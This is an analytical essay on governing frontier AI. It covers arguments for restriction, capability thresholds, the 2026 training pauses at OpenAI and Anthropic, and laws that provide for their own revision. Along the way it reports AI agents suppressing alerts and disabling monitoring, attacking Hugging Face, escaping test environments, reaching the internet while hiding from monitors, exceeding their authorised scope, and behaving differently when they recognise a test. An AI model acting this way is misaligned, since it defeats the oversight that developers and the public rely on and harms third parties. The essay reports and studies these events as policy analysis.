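Monitoring may become harder as models improve. According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The salmon farms in New Zealand did not have this problem, because the fish could not interfere with the water tests.

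Outside scrutiny is still narrow. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning in June. METR has since asked for much deeper access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI*, it wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has announced a pilot programme that gives METR and three other organisations access to experimental models and training data. This is an improvement, but the company under investigation still sets the limits. Apollo Research, one of the three, may study only models and training periods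 agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material.

When OpenAI talks about proceeding gradually, it mainly means that each model should be somewhat more capable than the last. Van de Poel also wants the number of people exposed to grow slowly. OpenAI said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. At that scale, an update that seriously harmed one user in 100,000 within a week would harm about 9,000 people if everyone received it at once, but about 90 if 1 percent received it first. The trial before the GPT-4o update shows that testing an update on a small group is not enough if the company measures only what users like.

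**Lock-in.** Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries that is more than half the population, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 percent. The number of users doesn't show how hard it would be to stop using AI. A company that has dismissed its translators would find it much harder to stop than someone who asks a chatbot for recipes, so a regulator would need to measure how heavily people rely on AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that deep adoption takes decades, there is still time to avoid much of the lock-in.

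OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* says that "everyone who is affected by this technology should have a significant say" in its development. The company has invited public comments on its rules for how models should behave, but commenters cannot block a release, and OpenAI can ignore their comments. The California lawsuit gives an elected official some influence, but only after the harm has happened.

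Unlike a ChatGPT user, who can stop using the product, Hugging Face could not have withdrawn from a test it knew nothing about. Under Van de Poel's framework, preventing such harm and compensating for what cannot be reversed would therefore matter more. California argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' "unsafe experiments". It is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by both of the named OpenAI organisations, the penalties would come to $400,000. Counting each of the 17,600 actions that the state says the agents took against Hugging Face in the same way would bring them to $88 million. The smaller sum would give a company of OpenAI's size little reason to delay a test that it could not yet contain.

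## The case for restricting frontier AI until more is known

Hugging Face recovered from the attack by OpenAI's agents, but people who want to restrict frontier AI worry about failures that nobody could repair. In a 2002 paper, "Existential Risks", the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument about dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People have learned from car crashes, epidemics and Chernobyl because there were survivors. An existential disaster might leave none, so Bostrom concluded that trial and error cannot work for such risks and that people have to act beforehand.

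Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, applied this to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their case, and that of more moderate supporters of restriction, has four steps:

1. Some failures of highly capable AI could not be corrected afterwards.
2. Developers cannot reliably tell beforehand which system would fail in that way.
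3. Lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones.
4. Development past some point should therefore wait until people know more.

The first three steps show only that going ahead is a gamble. The fourth follows only if waiting would improve the odds enough to justify the benefits lost by the delay.

### Whether a failure could be beyond correction

OpenAI replaced a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. A developer could not do this with a model that had copied itself onto other people's computers and could evade the developer's attempts to find it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI far more intelligent than people would pursue goals nobody intended and kill everyone in the process.

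Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Critics reply that all this is speculative. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, accepts that the feared harm is serious enough for the precautionary principle. But it doubts that the knowledge condition is met, because experts disagree strongly about what AI will do. It adds that nobody can currently judge whether AI's harms would be worse than forgoing its benefits.

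The strength of this objection depends on the harm in question. Amodei's botnet has a plausible mechanism, and the attack on Hugging Face provides some direct evidence for it. The evidence that AI could cause human extinction is much thinner. It is mostly arguments about systems that do not exist yet, and experts who know those arguments well still disagree. Taleb and colleagues' reasoning about ruin would make even a small chance of extinction decisive, but it cannot establish that the chance is real. Still, disagreement among experts is not evidence of safety, and Ethics Unwrapped itself ends by saying that "better safe than sorry" is not bad advice when experts are using the word "apocalypse".

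### Whether developers could tell beforehand

Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies grow AI systems rather than build them. Engineers design a training process, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well. Nobody chooses the individual numbers or can yet read a model's goals from them with any confidence. Tests may not show how a capable model will behave elsewhere, because it may recognise a test and behave differently outside it.

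Amodei (2026) is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor why he expects to find out in time if he is wrong. The complaint seems right, because a promise to stop on discovering the danger is worth little if developers cannot discover it beforehand, as the second step claims. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside each company. They would have less reason than the company to explain away a bad sign, but they would rely on much the same tests.

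### Whether weaker systems teach enough

Engineers can test every part of a space probe on the ground, but the probe has to work the first time in space, where nobody can reach it to fix a fault. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers face a similar problem, because they can study any number of models too weak to escape their control but must then succeed on the first attempt with one strong enough to escape.

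The objection is that researchers can learn from weaker systems. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

His comparison also supports the case for restriction. If people could learn so little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may also learn little about much stronger models from those of 2026. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) similarly concedes that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

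Both sides can be partly right. Suppose a developer gives a safety method a 60 percent chance of working on every model, a 20 percent chance of failing on every model, and a 20 percent chance of working on weak models but failing on one strong enough to evade control. Good results on weak models rule out the second possibility, so the chance that the method will fail on the strong model drops from 40 percent to 25 percent (20 divided by 80). That is valuable to learn, but more good results on weak models will never bring the figure below 25 percent.

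Evidence that strong models fail in the same ways as weak ones would lower it further, as would early warnings from models that misbehave before they are strong enough to do irreparable damage. The attack on Hugging Face may have been such a warning, since it came from a model that people could still stop.

### Three different requests

Supporters of restriction want different things. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for the means to slow down, and Amodei's September essay calls for a slower pace.

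| Text | Request | Supporters | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | More than 71,000 signatures, including those of the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell | "Broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | American support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki | No condition, since it asks for no slowdown yet |
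| Amodei | Slower improvement in AI capabilities, without halting training | The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it | He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work before models reach critical levels |

The Statement would not restrict today's chatbots. How much it would restrict depends on the definition of superintelligence, and its supporters have used two. The preamble describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, says "most cognitive tasks", a threshold that developers would reach sooner.

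Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. As he describes it, the requirement resembles the approval that drug companies must get. But a drug company can apply with its own trial results, whereas no single AI developer can produce the scientific consensus or public support that the proposal calls for.

The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 percent wanted work on superhuman AI either suspended until it was proven safe or banned (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to come from the 5 percent who supported the present lack of regulation, but whether people support the lack of regulation is a different question from whether they want a race.

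*Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI that does AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. It argues that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Some signatories have doubts about slowing down at all. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The letter therefore preserves the option to slow down, in roughly the economists' sense of an option, and people who disagree about AI's dangers can consistently support it.

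Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In November he proposed legislation with speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without adequate human control.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may gain from rules that keep every company in its current position. This possible conflict of interest is a good reason for someone outside the industry to set the pace, but it does not show that the present pace is safe.

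Team Human, a later campaign by online video makers, is blunter. Its *#TeamHuman* calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the two-sentence statement gives no condition for ending the slowdown.

### The benefits that waiting would delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people will die because of delay. Ethics Unwrapped mentions AI's contribution to vaccine development and to predicting protein shapes, and repeats Sunstein's complaint that supporters of precaution overlook such losses.

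Signatories of the Statement reply that people can get cures and other benefits without superintelligence, by using AI tools designed for particular problems in health, energy or education. This is partly convincing, since scientists already use specialised programs to study proteins. But nobody knows how many of the benefits need a more general system, and Amodei expects large benefits from general ones.

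Rough arithmetic suggests that the disagreement depends on how likely people think advanced AI is to cause human extinction, and on how much a delay would reduce that risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, so that 30 million more people would die for each year of delay. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points (30 million divided by 8 billion). Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent should therefore accept the delay if a year of research would remove a twenty-fifth of the risk, but someone who puts it at 0.1 percent should refuse, because even removing all of the risk would not be enough.

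Other critics prefer rules for specific applications to a general restriction. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that rules derived from the precautionary principle suit older AI, built to analyse large sets of data, better than chatbots, and recommends case-based rules instead. Case-based rules could deal well with a medical chatbot that gives bad advice, but not with tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

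### Rivals who carry on

Delaying frontier AI would reduce the danger only if other developers waited too. President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that White House officials and leading figures in Silicon Valley had already accused the Future of Life Institute of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and cede ground to China.

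The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also criticized Amodei's proposal, describing it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance (quoted in Alberto Romero, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while the United States slows down.

Amodei cites the rivalry as a reason not to pause. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other kind of national strength.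 Winning the race would offer no protection if nobody could control the AI.

The objection is strong against one country stopping alone and much weaker against an agreement that binds everyone. Amodei seems to partly accept this. He describes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. Mowshowitz would like him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined.

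Any agreement would need a way to detect violations. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not. Amodei's model for a limit on AI self-improvement is the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, but those limited missiles, which satellites can count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

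Gan cites research suggesting that chip monitoring could verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or only running one. If so, a ban on training runs above a certain size may be easier to enforce than a limit on how fast AI improves, even though it would require countries to give up more.

### What research would continue, and what would end the restriction

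To show that a restriction on frontier AI would be a precaution and not a permanent ban, its supporters need to say what research would go on in the meantime, which models it would study, and what finding would be enough to lift the restriction.

One objection is that safety research needs capable models, so restricting AI until more is known would stop the research needed to learn more. This objection is stronger against a ban on using today's models than against a ban on training more capable ones. If Amodei's gold mine comparison is right, researchers could keep learning from current models for years. They would probably run out of things to learn from them eventually, but nobody knows when.

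The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the research Amodei has in mind as alignment with human values, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and more time for testing. Capabilities would keep improving meanwhile, so the research would have to keep up with them.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed more definite terms, which Gan summarises. Developers would have to devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers and to safety research that outsiders can inspect. They would also face limits on which model they could use for research and on how much risk they could take each month. The monthly risk limit comes closest to a rule for when to proceed, but it requires an estimate of the monthly chance of catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ enormously.

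Gan's model also implies that slowing down is not enough by itself. Some of the danger comes from each step up in capability, and some from every month that a dangerous model is in use. A slower pace leaves the first kind of danger unchanged and adds to the second. If a model carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month, keeping it in use for an extra year adds a risk of about 11 percent. The delay is worthwhile only if researchers learn enough in that time to offset the added risk. In one of Gan's scenarios, shifting more computing power from serving customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, and in a milder one from 25 percent to 14 percent. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which is disputed.

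The Statement on Superintelligence makes consensus and public support conditions for ending the prohibition, but it does not specify whose agreement would count as a consensus, how to measure public support, or what research would help meet these conditions. It allows work on any model below superintelligence, including models far stronger than today's. That leaves plenty to study, but developers may learn how capable a model is only after training it, so they could build superintelligence by accident. Bengio, one of the signatories, wants scientists to learn how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Taken literally, this standard is as demanding as proof of harmlessness.

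More testing would not meet the condition either. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails in fewer than one session in a million, testers would need about three million sessions without a failure. A large company could run that many, but the result would mean little if the model could detect that it was being tested.

A more useful condition might be a test of the tools for examining models. Independent researchers could secretly train harmful goals into some current models, leave others unchanged, and ask developers to identify the altered ones. If the developers' methods caught nearly all of them, across several companies and model sizes, governments could allow the next size up and repeat the test. As with the New Zealand salmon farms, expansion would proceed in stages, each requiring a clear result.

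Someone who takes the third step of the argument literally could not accept this, because if lessons from weaker systems never carry over, no experiment on a weaker system can justify building a stronger one. The restriction would last until somebody solved the problem by theory alone. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this position. They want an international treaty to stop the development of more capable AI, with inspectors watching even fairly small collections of advanced chips. They have suggested that people might have to make themselves more intelligent, perhaps through biotechnology, before they could build such an AI safely. Meeting that condition would end the restriction, but it could take generations. People who think only that lessons from weaker systems may fail to carry over can accept a much shorter wait, if they say which experiments would change their minds.

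## Thresholds, pauses and revisable laws for frontier AI

AI companies and lawmakers have mostly settled on an approach between free release and general restriction. A developer may go ahead by default, but is expected to add safeguards or stop if a particular warning sign appears. The protection this gives depends on which signs count, who looks for them and who can order a halt.

### How a capability threshold works

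The usual warning sign is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could help to cause severe harm unless its developer protects it better. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, most of which use such thresholds. A typical policy has five steps:

1. The company describes how a model could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.
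2. It names the ability that would make this possible.
3. It tests its models for that ability, trying to draw out their best performance.
4. If a model has the ability, the company adds safeguards against misuse and protects the model's weights from theft.
5. If the safeguards are not good enough, it halts release or development.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of the twelve policies it examined set conditions for halting release, and eight set conditions for halting development. One of those eight was an Anthropic policy that the company has since replaced.

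OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels of capability. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. The fixed comparison with 2021 is sensible because if OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, every increase in danger might look small, as the damage to the space shuttle's seals did.

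Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version, adds a second kind of threshold in some areas, called Tracked Capability Levels. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes this addition but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

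The same complaint applies to OpenAI, which says that an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do but company leaders make the final decision.

A threshold can only cover a danger that somebody has thought of, so it deals with uncertainty better than ignorance. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every training run or test in which models used tools. It has since extended monitoring to all such training and tests of its more capable models, which suggests it had misjudged where the danger lay.

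It also matters how sure a company must be that a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and immediately tightened its controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, more tests then showed that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced this on 1 September. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have spent more than three weeks working on a Critical model under weaker rules.

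Companies are less clear about how good the safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that under the same version OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The reasoning is that a second dangerous model adds less danger than the first. That may be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, they will all end up following the standards of the least careful company.

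### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not build them in time. On 24 February 2026 it published a new version without that commitment.

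*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's two main reasons for the change. First, if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less responsible developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Second, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force the company to pause or pay for very costly safeguards. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

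Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it decided to go ahead with its models, and a list of safety goals that it says are not "hard commitments". It once planned to adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing its models, but now only recommends this for the whole industry.

The old commitment was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Even so, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies. But they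 conclude that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not follow.

They are right about honesty, but if a company has a reason to hide that a model has crossed a threshold, someone else can do the testing. Anthropic instead removed the consequence of crossing the threshold. Under the new policy, it could publish a report concluding that the risk across the industry was unacceptably high and release the model anyway.

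The argument from competition is also less decisive than it sounds. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic did slow down alone nine months after dropping its commitment, though only by weeks.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work during 2026. In each case the company itself decided what to stop and when to start again.

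| Pause | Trigger | What the company stopped | What it wanted before resuming | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's possible Critical abilities | Some training for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Better isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment | None announced |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days | Fixes for the weaknesses its own agents found | METR and Redwood had not verified fixes to flaws they had found |
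| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Doubts about the model's behaviour | The release planned for October | Compliance with its own safety standards | None announced |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | The first stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | Enough progress on security and alignment | Evaluators working inside the company |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause. The company temporarily stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models meant for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones, and the large run was still on hold when OpenAI described the pause on 18 August. The smaller runs were a reasonable way to learn during a restriction, provided the larger model behaved like the smaller ones.

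OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof during an alarm. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI took an alert before the attack on Hugging Face to be part of the test. Under the new rule, staff would need conclusive grounds for that belief. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

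On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from their environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

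OpenAI learned a good deal from the pause. One flaw the agents found was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, and its maintainers have since released corrected versions. About its own systems, OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do so with effort.

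Outsiders had little chance to judge whether this was enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had described several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked this.

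Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, names it as a model the company held back to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions. It is a check on the company's managers but is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

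In August, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, soon after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. It announced these measures in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The delay in November was different because nothing had gone wrong. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the pause and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety,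 security and compliance work.

Training is due to begin in January unless Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress, but outsiders cannot apply "dissatisfied" as a standard. The company's internal evaluators could make the decision easier to check if they are free to publish what they find.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier, but safety researchers also have half as long to study each advance. The article also reports that Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence because prices move for many reasons, but the rise doesn't suggest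 that investors punished the company for slowing down.

These pauses met some of the standards of provisional precaution. They were short and limited to particular work, and at least in September the company used the time to find out what was wrong. But they fell well short on the conditions for ending them. OpenAI and Anthropic set their own conditions, in general terms, and judged for themselves whether they had met them, whereas the New Zealand salmon company needed the council's approval to build and to expand.

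The published thresholds, which are supposed to prompt action before something goes wrong, also played a smaller part than one would expect from the policies. Astra's possible Critical abilities contributed to the August pause, but so did the attack on Hugging Face, and the September pause followed another containment failure.

OpenAI is now changing the thresholds as its models reach them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023. It has learned a lot since then and may well make the rules stricter. But a company that revises a limit just as its models reach it can also persuade itself to relax it. It is also unclear who will do the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic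 risks, but OpenAI says the team remains.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

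A shared measure would make it harder for companies to choose convenient tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because the scores depend on its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

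### Laws that provide for their own revision

Governments could enforce thresholds, but so far they have mostly required companies to write their own. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds, and to comply with it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further by requiring companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

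A company that is legally required to follow its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) has published one that applies only the relevant parts of its voluntary policy. Separate documents like these let a company make more ambitious promises that aren't legally binding and drop them later.

These laws will need revision, because AI changes quickly, but they differ in how well they provide for gathering the evidence in time.

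The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. The Commission can also change the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Wider evaluations are due in 2028 and 2029, and every four years after that. For the most capable models, the evidence will include reports of serious incidents and companies' own risk assessments.

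There will be less evidence on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and, for some, August 2028. If the first broad evaluation takes place by August 2028 as planned, the Commission will have about eight months' experience of the duties for the earlier group and none for the later one. In the meantime, companies may use the systems without the monitoring and incident reports that the duties would have produced. The postponement gives companies and regulators time to prepare, but it is a poor way to find out whether the rules are too strict.

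California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and, as Williams and Freund note, to send it quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. From 2027, the state's emergency office will publish an annual summary of incidents, and its technology department will recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions. This comes close to planned adaptive regulation, but the recommendations concern which models and companies the law covers, not whether the companies' thresholds are set at the right level.

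**New York and Illinois.** New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will publish annual reports. Because the state will receive reports from several companies, officials may notice a pattern that no single company can see. Illinois requires audits, which could correct the other laws' reliance on evidence that comes largely from the companies themselves. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will not discover that the framework was too weak. To help legislators revise the law, auditors would also have to examine the tests and thresholds.

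All of these laws rely heavily on incident reports, which can show that a rule is too lax but rarely that it is too strict. If a safeguard blocks useful medical research, nobody files a report. Officials could correct this by asking companies how often their safeguards block legitimate users, or by comparing similar models released under different restrictions.

Anthropic has proposed a federal law whose criteria the government would reconsider at least once a year. The Decoder reports that the law would initially cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and have large AI revenues or research budgets. The criteria would eventually use capabilities instead of computing power. Capabilities are closer to what people worry about, and developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. But capabilities are harder to measure, so a law based on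 them would depend on the quality of the tests.

### Radical Optionality

A government that doubts it knows enough to regulate could first make itself able to. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, make the case for this roughly as follows:

1. AI might transform society within about ten years, and its benefits will probably outweigh its risks.
2. Nobody knows how or when this will happen, or which rules would work best.
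3. Governments will eventually need some rules, because the technology has military and other security uses.
4. The institutions needed to make and enforce good rules take a long time to build.
5. Governments should therefore build them now, and avoid heavy regulation until it is clearly necessary.

They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, information sharing between allied governments, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, the capacity to test models before release, and voluntary standards for protecting model weights. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but place a negligible burden on companies. They reject a more precautionary approach partly because it would drive developers to other countries and gives little guidance about what to regulate. The second criticism is fair to people who want to restrict AI without saying why, but not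 to those who propose a halt once AI reaches a specified capability.

Building regulatory capacity early can be worthwhile even if a serious danger from AI is unlikely. Suppose the capacity costs 2 and takes three years to build. If a serious danger then appears, a government that has the capacity can prevent a loss of 100, while one that starts from nothing can prevent only 20 of it. If the chance of such a danger is 10 percent, the capacity is worth 8 on average (0.1 × 80), four times what it costs. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore agree to build regulatory capacity.

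On the same numbers, preparation may also come too late, because if the danger appears next year, the capacity will be unfinished and may prevent very little. Amodei used to favour modest measures that kept options open, but he no longer thinks they are enough. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), he argued in June that the evidence of AI's power and risk had become "undeniable". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, because AI advances much faster than legislation.

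Winter and Bullock also include mandatory testing, but a test would impose more than a negligible burden if it could delay a release, and would only supply information if it could not. They write that almost anything governments can do to improve the odds of a good outcome, even marginally, would be worth its cost. That reasoning would justify an expensive restriction that improved the odds as easily as it would justify a new government office.

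Preparation can also replace action. A legislature that has set up a testing institute can tell voters it is dealing with AI, and answer each new warning by asking the institute for another report. Even if officials learn that a model is dangerous, they can't stop it if they first need a new law. A legislature could avoid this by granting them that power in advance and stating when they may use it. For example, the law might let them suspend a training run if independent testers found that the model could break into well-protected systems by itself and the developer could not show that it was contained. Companies would bear almost no cost unless that happened, and the power could expire after three years unless the legislature renewed it.
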